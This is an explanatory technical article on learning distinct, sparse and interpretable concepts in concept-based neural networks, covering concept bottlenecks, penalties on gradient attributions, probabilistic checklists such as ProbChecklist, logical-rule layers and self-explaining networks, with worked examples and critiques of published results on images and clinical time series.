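# Learning distinct and sparse interpretable concepts from images and time series

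## What a learned concept is and why it needs constraints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first turns a raw input, such as an image or a medical signal, into a short list of numbers, each meant to represent a concept that a person can recognise. It then predicts from that list alone. Researchers build such models for medicine and other fields where someone may need to check the reason for a prediction as well as its accuracy. Some of these models need people to label the concepts in advance. Others learn their own concepts, and researchers add terms to the training objective to make those concepts easier to understand.

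### Pixels, time steps and concepts

A computer stores a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, as a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers. Many explanation methods colour each pixel by how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. But people recognise a 7 by strokes and other larger features rather than by single pixels, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) point out in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They also found pixel explanations to be fragile. When they added faint random noise to a digit, the classifier's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, yet several popular methods' explanations of the prediction changed considerably.

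Suppose we have a patient's hourly heart rate over 24 hours. Unlike a single pixel, a single reading of 112 beats per minute means something by itself. But a clinician mostly wants to know whether the rate jumped and whether it stayed high, which no single reading can show. A jump at hour 9 may also mean much the same as one at hour 14. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who may struggle with "timestep 47" but can relate to "onset of tachycardia", the start of an abnormally fast heartbeat.

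A *concept* is a quantity computed from the input that is meant to stand for something of this larger kind, such as a stroke in a digit or a peak in heart rate. The part of the model that computes concepts, the *concept extractor*, maps an input $x$ to $k$ numbers, $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x))$. Each $h_i(x)$ is a *concept activation*, which indicates how strongly, or how probably, concept $i$ is present in $x$. Together, the $k$ concepts form the *concept basis*. The rest of the model, $f$, takes only the activations as input, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = f(h(x))$. For the 7, the extractor might replace 784 grey values with 0.9 for "horizontal bar at the top" and 0.1 for "closed loop".

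That definition says "meant to" because a learned concept may turn out to have no interpretation that is meaningful to humans. De Felice and colleagues reserve the name "concept" for variables that have one, but most work on learned concepts uses the word for whatever the extractor outputs, before it is known whether an interpretation fits.

### Concepts from labels and concepts from the task

The most direct way to make a concept mean something is to have people label it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with training examples that come as triples $(x, c, y)$: an input, the true values of its concepts, and the label to predict. In the version where they train both parts of the model together, training minimises

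$$L_Y\big(f(h(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(h_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the label, $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count.

Koh and colleagues tested their model on knee x-rays, where it grades arthritis using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, where it identifies one of 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the model did slightly better than an ordinary network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it did somewhat worse, misidentifying 19.9% of the photographs against 17.5%. The model's advantage is that a user can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with the true values, the error fell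 from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

As they acknowledge, the drawback is that someone has to supply $c$ for the training examples. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the human effort this takes as enormous. The bird labels came from a widely used dataset but were still so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. Knee x-rays are easier to label because radiologists already grade arthritis by an agreed list of signs.

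Signals are harder to label because a concept may appear and disappear within one recording, so it may need a label at every time step. One intensive-care dataset that appears below has 6,912 training patients with ten signals each, recorded hourly for a day. One yes-or-no label per signal per hour would require about 1.66 million labels. De Felice and colleagues think this work is manageable because large language models can propose and annotate concepts, and people could label only every *n*th time step. They still regard labels from human experts as the gold standard.

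The alternative is to learn concepts from the task alone. The training data are just pairs $(x, y)$, and the extractor can compute anything that helps to predict $y$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks are the best-known example. This approach needs no concept annotations, but, as Sinha and Zhang observe, the concepts have no names and tend to be useful for the task rather than explainable.

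Two results from the x-ray experiments suggest how much such concepts can differ from those experts use. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so that concept errors barely counted, the activations lost enough of their clinical meaning that inserting the *true* concept values made predictions slightly worse. They also trained a self-explaining network on the x-rays and tested how well a linear formula could recover the ten clinical concepts from it. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the models with concept labels. These results give little reason to expect a network to learn experts' concepts without labels for them, though they come from one dataset, and a network could in principle find good concepts that radiologists do not use.

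### Penalties and the penalty weight

Without concept labels, researchers have to steer the concepts in some other way, and most do it through the loss. The loss is the single number that training tries to make small by adjusting the weights. To the prediction loss they add a penalty $R$, which grows when the concepts have some unwanted property:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda R.$$

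A *diversity penalty* grows as two concepts become more similar. A *sparsity penalty* grows with the number or size of the non-zero parts of some quantity, which always needs to be specified. The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters relative to the prediction loss.

Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A predicts well but has near-duplicate concepts, with a prediction loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.90. Model B predicts less well but has cleaner concepts, with a loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.10. Training minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the totals are 0.145 for A and 0.205 for B, so training favours A. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.55 and 0.25, so it favours B. The totals are equal at $\lambda = 0.125$. The data don't determine which side of that value is right, so whoever trains the model decides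 how much accuracy to give up for cleaner concepts.

A loss can include several penalties, each with its own weight. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021), which learns concepts from text without labels, uses $L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_O L_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{div}}$. The overlap term discourages concepts from selecting the same parts of the text, and the diversity term discourages them from having similar internal representations.

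### Gradient attribution

To penalise concepts for reacting to the same thing, one needs a measure of what a concept reacts to. A common choice is the *gradient attribution*, the derivative of a concept activation with respect to each input value:

$$a^i_j(x) = \frac{\partial h_i(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

*TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) interprets $a^i_j(x)$ as the activation's sensitivity to the input value $x_j$. If $x_j$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the activation changes by about $\epsilon \cdot a^i_j(x)$.

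For example, if an input has two values, the concept $h_1(x) = x_1^2 + 0.1\,x_2$ has an activation of 0.38 at $x = (0.6,\ 0.2)$. Its attribution there is the vector of derivatives, $(2x_1,\ 0.1) = (1.2,\ 0.1)$. This predicts that raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds about 0.012 to the activation, close to the exact increase of 0.0121. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 adds only 0.001. Near this input, the concept depends almost entirely on $x_1$.

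An attribution describes the concept's response only near the given input. At $x = (0,\ 0.2)$ the attribution is $(0,\ 0.1)$, which makes $x_1$ look irrelevant, although the concept would respond strongly to a large change in it. For an image, the attributions form a grid the size of the image, which researchers usually show as a heat map.

### When two concepts turn out to be one

An experiment in *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) shows what can happen without penalties. Each input was a sequence of four MNIST digits, and the label was "yes" when at least three of four conditions held, such as the second digit being odd. The model learned two concepts per image and fed all eight into a checklist, a classifier that outputs "yes" when at least *T* of *M* yes-or-no concepts are true. Training used only the final label,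 not the conditions.

It reached 95.48% accuracy, but for the second image, the heat maps of the two concepts overlapped so much that Makhija and colleagues call the representations "almost identical". In the intensive-care records behind the label count above, they also found identical attributions for the two concepts learned from diastolic blood pressure. They judged this by eye from a handful of examples, and matching heat maps do not strictly prove that the activations match. Still, the two concepts seem to tell a user the same thing about the digit.

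A model can learn duplicate concepts without losing accuracy. If it adds up its concepts as $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$ and $h_2$ is a copy of $h_1$, the result is $(w_1 + w_2)h_1$, so the prediction loss is the same as if the model used $h_1$ alone with the combined weight. The same can happen in a checklist. If eight concepts form four identical pairs, each true pair counts twice, so "at least six of eight" is the same rule as "at least three of four". *EDUCE* (2019), a method for text, adds a separate term to its loss because, without concept labels, there is no guarantee that concepts will not overlap.

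General-purpose regularisers, penalties or training techniques meant to improve accuracy on new data, may not help keep units distinct. On a temperature-forecasting dataset, Jeffares and colleagues found that two standard regularisers, shrinking the weights and randomly switching off units during training, made the attributions of different units *more* alike.

Penalties on the concepts themselves did separate them in the digit experiment. With strong penalties on the gradient attributions, one concept came to depend on the upper half of the image and seemed to detect a horizontal line or slight curve, while the other depended on the centre and seemed to detect a vertical line. Accuracy fell to 79.28%, slightly below the 79.56% that a model would score by always predicting the negative class, since only 20.44% of the examples were positive. The penalised model still identified 97.8% of the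 positives, but it misclassified more than a quarter of the negatives. Milder penalties reduced accuracy by only two to three percentage points.

### Distinct, sparse and covering the input

Researchers want the concepts in a concept basis to be *distinct*, so that no two resemble each other, and *sparse*, so that a person has only a little to look at. They also want good *coverage*, meaning that the concepts together represent most of the relevant content of the input.

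Papers often conflate sparsity, distinctness and coverage. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define diversity as representing inputs with few, non-overlapping concepts, which combines sparsity and distinctness. Distinctness doesn't guarantee coverage, though Makhija and colleagues want concepts to be distinct "so they can span the entire input vector". Two concepts that each depend on a different corner pixel in the image of the 7 are distinct and sparse, but they miss the digit. Two copies of a good stroke detector are sparse but not distinct. The loss term in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) doesn't guarantee coverage either. The paper calls for different concepts to cover different visual elements, but the term penalises similarity between concepts, so a basis could satisfy it while leaving out half the image.

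Coverage can also fail when several real concepts merge into one learned concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes how a bias towards simple solutions in training can cause this. If the task is only to predict whether a digit is odd, then 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 can all become a single concept. This is a failure if the "relevant" concepts include those needed to identify the digit, but not if they are only those needed to predict the label.

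"Sparse" has three meanings of its own, and a penalty for one need not deliver the others:

- **Few input values per concept.** A stroke concept depends on perhaps 40 of the 784 pixels. The sparsity penalty of Jeffares and colleagues acts here.
- **Few concepts per input.** Out of 20 concepts in the basis, this particular 7 activates two.
- **Few concepts per class.** The model uses only three of the 20 concepts to decide whether any image is a 7.

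A concept such as "the image is mostly dark" is not sparse in its inputs, because it depends on every pixel, but it could be the only concept active in an image. A model that uses few concepts per input may also use the same few every time. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reports that, on text, a concept model can collapse onto one small group of concepts for many different labels, and adds a penalty to spread use across more concepts.

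Ignoring noise is another separate property, although Makhija and colleagues mention it together with sparsity. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) helps define it by treating an input as produced by some concepts and some *nuisances*, which are everything else that shapes the input. A concept ignores noise if its activation stays the same when only the nuisances change. For the 7, the nuisances might be the thickness of the pen or specks from the scanner.

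Sparsity can even work against this. Suppose each hourly heart-rate reading has an independent measurement error of about 5 beats per minute. A concept that depends on one reading is as sparse as possible, but it has the full error. The average over the day depends on all 24 readings, and its error is only $5/\sqrt{24}$, or about 1 beat per minute.

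## Learning yes-or-no concepts through a checklist

A checklist outputs "yes" when enough concepts are ticked. This is about the simplest last step a concept-based model can have. Clinicians already use such lists, so they could follow how the concepts lead to the prediction and would only have to work out what the concepts mean.

Checklists are hard to combine with neural networks, however. A very small change in a network's weights normally changes none of the ticks, so the derivative of the prediction is zero and cannot guide training. *ProbChecklist*, the method that Makhija and colleagues tested on four-digit sequences, avoids this by training on the probability of each tick and rounding the probabilities to ticks afterwards.

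Earlier methods did not use derivatives. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021) chooses items by integer programming, a search over whole-number choices that can also certify whether a better checklist exists. This works when the candidate items come from the columns of a table, such as "temperature above 38". Images and heart-rate traces have no such columns, so a network has to create the items, and integer programming doesn't fit well with the gradual weight adjustments that train it.

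### From a signal to a tick

An intensive-care patient's data might include ten signals, such as heart rate, glucose and creatinine. ProbChecklist gives each signal its own concept extractor, a small neural network that outputs one or more numbers between 0 and 1. Each number $p_j$ represents the probability that concept $j$ is true. With two concepts per signal, the ten extractors produce $M = 20$ numbers.

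The next step is to compute the probability that at least $T$ of the $M$ concepts are true. ProbChecklist treats the concepts as independent once the input is known, which gives

$$P(\hat{y} = 1) = \sum_{c\,:\,\sum_j c_j \ge T}\ \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{c_j}(1-p_j)^{1-c_j}.$$

The sum runs over every combination $c$ of ticks (1) and blanks (0) that has at least $T$ ticks. Suppose there are three concepts with $p = (0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ and $T = 2$. Four combinations qualify:

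| True concepts | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 only | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 |
| 2 and 3 only | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 |

They add up to 0.624, which is the predicted probability of "yes". Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is $-\log P(\hat{y}=1)$ for a positive example and $-\log(1 - P(\hat{y}=1))$ for a negative one. Here the loss is 0.47 if the true label is "yes" and 0.98 if it is "no".

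This loss changes smoothly with every $p_j$, unlike a count of ticks. The derivative of $P(\hat{y}=1)$ with respect to $p_j$ equals the probability that exactly $T-1$ of the other concepts are true, because concept $j$ decides the outcome only in that case. In the example, the derivative is 0.56 for the first concept, 0.74 for the second and 0.42 for the third. Training passes these derivatives back through the extractors to adjust their weights. It can't adjust $T$ or the number of concepts $M$ this way, since both are whole numbers. Makhija and colleagues therefore tried several values of each, with $T$ between a quarter and a half of $M$.

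The independence assumption fails for duplicate concepts. If two concepts are copies and each has probability 0.7, they are either both true or both false, so the chance that both are true is 0.7, but the formula gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two agree only when the probability is 0 or 1, so the mismatch creates an incentive during training to make the copies more certain, but not to make them different.

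After training, ProbChecklist ticks concept $j$ if $p_j$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the example has two ticks and the answer is "yes". Makhija and colleagues choose $\tau$ using validation data, which are examples held back from training.

### Counting without listing every combination

Makhija and colleagues compute the sum by listing all $2^M$ combinations. To save time, they keep the whole list in memory. For 30 concepts, the list has about 1.07 billion combinations of 30 entries each, the most a graphics card with 48 GB of memory could hold. They give the size of this list as the main reason for using only ten signals with at most three concepts each, and they suggest that future work approximate the sum from fewer combinations.

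An exact shortcut already existed. It goes through the concepts one at a time and keeps track only of how many are true so far. Let $q_i(m)$ be the probability that exactly $m$ of the first $i$ concepts are true. Then

$$q_i(m) = p_i\, q_{i-1}(m-1) + (1-p_i)\, q_{i-1}(m).$$

Either concept $i$ is true and $m-1$ of the earlier ones were, or concept $i$ is false and $m$ of the earlier ones were. For the same three concepts, the calculation fills in this table:

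| Concepts so far | 0 true | 1 true | 2 true | 3 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | |
| First (0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | | |
| First two (0.6) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | |
| All three (0.2) | 0.032 | 0.344 | 0.516 | 0.108 |

The 0.42, for example, is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9. The last row gives 0.516 + 0.108 = 0.624, as before. For 30 concepts, the method needs 495 table entries below the starting row instead of a billion combinations. Each entry is computed using only sums and products, so the derivatives can still be computed.

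Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues had already used this recursion to train neural networks in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023). They needed the same probabilities for a different task, learning from groups of examples in which only the number or presence of positives is known. They show that computing all the probabilities takes on the order of $M^2$ steps, and they work with logarithms for numerical stability. *Fast Exact Inference for Recursive Cardinality Models* (2012) traces the idea back at least to a 1981 paper by Gail and colleagues, and *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (2021) derives it for models of epidemics.

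The limit of about 30 concepts therefore comes from the implementation, not from checklists themselves. With the recursion, ProbChecklist could have used all 34 time-varying measurements in the sepsis data below, with three concepts for each, although users might not want a checklist with 102 items.

Even with the full listing, training took less than an hour. On the digit task, with 16 concepts, ProbChecklist took about 46 minutes, while integer programming reached its one-hour limit and often failed to find the best checklist. On a sepsis task with ten concepts, integer programming was faster, taking 667 seconds to ProbChecklist's 995. Makhija and colleagues' general claim that their method is much faster doesn't hold there.

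### Accuracy and the majority class

Makhija and colleagues tested ProbChecklist on images, medical measurements and text. The digit task had four conditions: the first digit is even, the second is odd, the third is 4, 5 or 6, and the fourth is 6 or more. They ran two tests on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one using summary statistics of each patient's signals and the other using the signals themselves. They also predicted deaths in intensive care from a day of hourly signals, and identified medical abstracts that describe a neoplasm, or abnormal growth.

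In all of these tasks most examples are negative, so a model that always answers "no" has fairly high accuracy. But its *recall*, the share of actual positives it identifies, is zero. The table compares ProbChecklist with this trivial model and with a conventional classifier, either logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a small neural network.

| Task | Always "no": accuracy | ProbChecklist: accuracy | ProbChecklist: recall | Conventional model: accuracy | Conventional model: recall |
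|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 79.6% | 96.8% | 0.93 | 95.0% | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, summaries | about 63% | 62.6% | 0.35 | 65.0% | 0.48 |
| Sepsis, signals | about 63% | 63.7% | 0.35 | 63.5% | 0.23 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 75% | 77.6% | 0.25 | 76.1% | 0.23 |
| Medical abstracts | 78.1% | 83.2% | 0.62 | 80.2% | 0.14 |

ProbChecklist performs strongly on the digit task, beating the trivial model by 17 percentage points and finding more of the positives than the conventional model does. But the labels came from a checklist, so the task suits the method unusually well. The integer-programming baseline reached 79.56% accuracy with a recall of zero, so it was equivalent to the trivial model.

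There is little sign that ProbChecklist learned anything that made its sepsis predictions more accurate. Its recall on the summaries also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.316. Makhija and colleagues show the checklist from one of the better runs, which had an accuracy of 65.7% and a recall of 0.755. The items are easy to read because each is a threshold on a named measurement, but they aren't always sensible. One requires the standard deviation of troponin I, a blood marker of heart damage, to be at least 0. A standard deviation can't be negative, so every patient would meet this condition unless the researchers had rescaled the values or rounded the threshold.

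For deaths in intensive care, ProbChecklist is 2.6 points better than always answering "no", and it misses three quarters of the deaths, partly because Makhija and colleagues chose $\tau$ to maximise accuracy. They also tried maximising the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Among 1,000 patients of whom 250 die, the version tuned for accuracy would identify about 60 of the deaths and raise about 45 false alarms. The version tuned for F1 would identify about 145 and raise about 180. Its accuracy is lower, at 71.5%, but a hospital might well prefer it.

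False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, because the researchers discarded negative examples to reduce class imbalance. Only 8% of patients in the original sepsis dataset had sepsis, compared with about 37% in the version they used. If ProbChecklist kept the same recall and the same error rate on healthy patients, about 15% of its alarms in the original population would be correct, compared with the 61% reported in the paper.

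The checklist doesn't seem to limit performance on the mortality task. When Makhija and colleagues trained the same architecture with an ordinary classification loss, it reached 76.4% accuracy when tuned for accuracy and 67.7% when tuned for F1. The checklist versions in that comparison reached 76.6% and 71.5%. The signals and extractors may not provide enough information to predict deaths well.

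The gain on medical abstracts is clearer. ProbChecklist took its six concepts from BERT, a pre-trained language model whose weights stayed fixed, and required three ticks. To describe the concepts, Makhija and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict each one from the words in the abstract, and listed the words near the top of the tree. These words make the text concepts much easier to read than heat maps, but they describe the tree's approximation of a concept, so their accuracy depends on how closely the tree matches it.

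### Restricting what a concept can see

ProbChecklist's separate networks for each signal are examples of *focused extractors*, which restrict by design what a concept can depend on. The heart-rate extractor receives only heart rate, so its concepts cannot depend on glucose, however it is trained. Makhija and colleagues also mention image networks that receive only one part of the picture and decision trees that use only some of the input values.

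This guarantees that a heart-rate concept and a glucose concept never have overlapping gradient attributions, whatever the patient and without a penalty weight to tune. The two concepts can still give the user much the same information if the signals rise and fall together. A focused extractor also doesn't separate concepts within a signal. The two blood-pressure concepts with identical attributions came from a single focused extractor, which is why Makhija and colleagues also tried penalties on the attributions.

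Focused extractors also rule out some useful concepts. For example, "heart rate is high relative to blood pressure" depends on both signals, and a checklist can't reconstruct it exactly by counting separate ticks for each.

The experiments don't clearly show how much such restrictions reduce accuracy. When a conventional network received all the available measurements instead of the selected ten, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.0% on mortality and from 63.5% to 67.2% on sepsis. But the figures for these runs are inconsistent. The mortality network with all measurements identified 12.9% of deaths and 96.2% of survivors. If a quarter of the patients died, that gives an accuracy of 75%, not 80%. The sepsis figures have the same problem. Either these runs used a different mix of patients or some of the numbers are wrong, so I would not rely much on the apparent four-point loss.

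### What rounding does to the concepts

The model optimised in training and the checklist a clinician would use can give different predictions. Suppose three concepts each have probability 0.6 and all three must be true. The model computes a joint probability of $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so it predicts "no". Rounding each probability at $\tau = 0.5$ ticks all three concepts, so the checklist predicts "yes".

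With one concept per image, rounding lowered the digit model's accuracy from 86.0% to 72.6%, which is below the 79.6% for always answering "no". Recall rose from 0.41 to 0.98, but the share of negatives classified correctly fell from 98% to 66%. With four concepts per image, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.8%, probably because a single badly rounded concept is less likely to change the answer when the checklist has more items. If so, redundant concepts have a practical use, even though they make the checklist longer and harder to interpret.

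On the sepsis signals, rounding changed the types of errors more than their number. With three concepts per signal, it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 63.7% but lowered recall from 0.55 to 0.35.

The required count $T$ also affects accuracy. In the digit task, $T = 9$ gave 97.2% accuracy and $T = 12$ gave 81.4%, even though both can express the true rule of "at least three of four". If each image supplied four copies of its own condition, the count could only be 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16, so any $T$ from 9 to 12 would express that rule. A plausible reason for the gap is that small uncertainties add up during training. If twelve concepts each have probability 0.95 and the other four each have 0.05, the probability of at least nine ticks is above 0.99, but the probability of at least twelve is only about 0.6.

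The results for different values of $\tau$ are harder to interpret because the rows must either come from different networks or contain an error. Recall rose from 0.930 to 0.949 when $\tau$ went from 0.5 to 0.6, but raising $\tau$ in a fixed network can only remove ticks, which can't increase recall. Accuracy was 97.2% at 0.5 and 63.9% at 0.4, which would suggest that many concepts are close to the borderline if both rows were correct and came from the same network.

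*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses of accuracy from rounding in models that learn their concepts from labels. On bird photographs, accuracy was 75.2% with graded activations and 63.6% with yes-or-no ones. On animal photographs, it was 88.8% and 83.0%.

Rounding may have a benefit that such comparisons miss. A graded activation can carry information about the label beyond the concept's intended meaning, which researchers call *concept leakage*. A yes-or-no value can carry much less of this information. In *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell benign from malignant skin conditions, then tested them on a different dataset. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points for a standard model with graded concepts, 9.7 points for one with yes-or-no concepts,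 and 2.5 points for their own method, which combines yes-or-no concepts through learned logical rules. The F1 score of their method still fell by 12.5 points, so it didn't transfer as well as the accuracy suggests. Unlike ProbChecklist, their method rounds the concepts during training and approximates the derivatives that rounding removes, so it learns the rules from the same kind of yes-or-no values they will later use.

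### Other logical rules

A checklist only counts ticks, so an extra tick can never turn a "yes" into a "no". This means it can't express a rule like "white fur or brown fur, but not both". Vemuri and colleagues add a layer that combines pairs of concepts with logical operations such as "and", "or" and "exactly one of". They make these operations trainable by replacing each one with a smooth formula. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" becomes $a + b - 2ab$. The layer raised accuracy on the birds from 75.2% to 81.1%. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair, which the researchers attribute partly to redundancy in the layer. This result also suggests that many different sets of rules fit the data about equally well, so the rules in any one model aren't necessarily the "real" ones.

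Some logical networks have a similar rounding problem in their weights. In a neural disjunctive normal form model, each unit behaves roughly like an "and" or an "or" of its inputs. After training, researchers turn the units into written rules by dropping small weights and treating the rest as equal. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, show how this can change a unit's behaviour. In their example, two conditions have large weights and three have small ones. The best single rule requires all five conditions, but the trained unit also outputs "yes" when one of the three weaker conditions fails. They solve this by splitting the unit into three rules, which together reproduce its outputs exactly.

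That unit requires both strong conditions and at least two of the three weak ones, so it contains a small checklist. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) proves more generally that one such unit can represent any "at least $k$ of $n$" rule. For example, if five inputs are each $+1$ or $-1$ and all have a weight of 1, their sum minus 2 is positive exactly when at least four of them are $+1$.

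### Checklists with items written by a language model

Another way to get readable concepts is to write them in words from the start. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) use a large language model to propose yes-or-no rules about a patient's measurements, including changes over time and ratios between two measurements. A program tests each rule on patient data, and a second language-model agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense. A third agent proposes checklists from the remaining rules, and the system keeps the one that performs best on validation data.

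They compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Their system, AgentScore, averaged 0.71 over eight hospital tasks, against 0.62 for the integer-programming checklists and 0.72 for logistic regression. The integer-programming method did better on three of the eight tasks. The researchers also asked 18 clinicians to compare four AgentScore checklists with scores from another method, assuming both were equally accurate. Two thirds preferred AgentScore overall, 6% preferred the other method, and the rest had no preference.

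AgentScore doesn't learn concepts from raw images, and its rules can use only summaries that the researchers defined in advance. The advantage is that every item has a meaning before training starts. This makes AgentScore a serious alternative to ProbChecklist for hospital measurements, though not for x-rays.

The program also has its own way of keeping items distinct. Before accepting a rule, it checks how far the positive patients the rule catches overlap with those caught by each rule already in the pool. This compares which patients the rules catch, whereas gradient attributions compare which inputs they use. Removing the check lowered average AUROC slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69.

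Some overlap between items remains, and it can be useful. One AgentScore checklist, for mortality in cystic fibrosis, has four items worth one point each and flags a patient as high-risk at two points. One item is lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another is lung function at or below 30%. A patient who meets the second also meets the first, so very poor lung function adds two points and is enough to flag the patient as high-risk.

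## Making concepts carry enough of the input

A prediction loss rewards only information that helps predict the label. In the earlier odd-or-even task, a single "odd" concept would therefore be enough, even though it only restates the label.

Researchers therefore add training terms that reward concepts for carrying more of the input. Some terms reward concepts from which a second network can rebuild the input. Others reward only extra information about the label, which is easier to achieve but leaves out more of the input.

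### Self-explaining neural networks

The self-explaining neural network, or SENN, of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the model that most later work starts from. It computes

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where the $h_i(x)$ are concept activations and the $\theta_i(x)$ are weights that a second network calculates afresh for each input. Suppose an image has activations of 0.8 for "diagonal stroke" and 0.3 for "curved base", and their weights for the class "7" are 2 and −1. The score for "7" is then 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, and a user can see how much each concept contributed.

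Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for the concepts. *Fidelity* means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, *diversity* means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent it, and *grounding* means that people can understand each concept immediately. For fidelity, they train the concept extractor as an autoencoder, with a decoder network that tries to rebuild the input as $\hat{x}$ from the activations alone. For diversity, they encourage sparse activations. They have no training term for grounding, but they show users the training examples that activate a concept most. These examples may help people interpret the concept but can't make the concept itself more interpretable.

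The full loss is

$$L_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda L_\theta(f) + \xi L_h(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $L_y$ is the prediction loss, $L_h$ grows with the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and $L_\theta$ is a stability term. The stability term is there because the weights could otherwise change so quickly from one input to the next that they would explain nothing. It is

$$L_\theta(f) = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert,$$

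where $J_h(x)$ is the matrix of all the concepts' gradient attributions. The first part is how the output really responds to a small change in the input. The second is how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference is $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)$, so the penalty is zero if the weights are locally constant.

For example, suppose a model has one input value, one concept $h(x) = x$ and the weight $\theta(x) = 1 + 10x$. At $x = 0.2$ the weight is 3, which suggests that the output rises three times as fast as the concept. But the output is $f(x) = x + 10x^2$, and its derivative at that point is 5. The explanation is off by 2, which is the size of the penalty.

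The stability term makes the weights more trustworthy, but only the reconstruction term trains the concepts to carry more of the input. Neither term lowers accuracy much on MNIST. The network scored 99.11% with $\lambda = 0$ and 98.7% with $\lambda = 1$, the strongest setting tried.

The concepts were less convincing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Many represented a dominant colour or a pattern such as stripes, and the network classified a deer as a ship, apparently because of a blue background. Training with a reconstruction loss may encourage such concepts, since the loss usually weights every pixel equally. If a deer's eyes fill 4 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving them out adds much less to the loss than leaving out the background.

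### The Bottleneck Concept Learner

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang and colleagues keep SENN's idea of an extra training task but change how the model finds concepts. Their Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL) detects each concept at particular places in the image.

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors $F$, each describing one region. BotCL also learns one vector $c_\kappa$ for each concept $\kappa$. A mechanism based on *slot attention* compares this vector with every position in the grid:

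$$a_\kappa = \phi\big(Q(c_\kappa)^\top K(F')\big), \qquad t_\kappa = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{\kappa m}\Big).$$

Here $F'$ is the grid with position information added, $Q$ and $K$ are small networks, and $\phi$ scales the results to between 0 and 1. The attention map $a_\kappa$ shows where the concept is, and $t_\kappa$ is its activation. If three positions have attention values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is 1.8 and the activation is 0.95. If all the values are near zero, so is the activation. The classifier is a weighted sum of the activations, $\hat{y} = Wt$, with the same weights for every image.

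The training loss has five parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_{\text{con}} L_{\text{con}} + \lambda_{\text{dis}} L_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_{\text{qua}} L_{\text{qua}}.$$

The first is the prediction loss. The second, $L_R$, is the loss for the extra task, which has two versions. The reconstruction version averages $\lVert D(t) - x \rVert^2$ over a batch of images, where the decoder $D$ receives only the $k$ activations.

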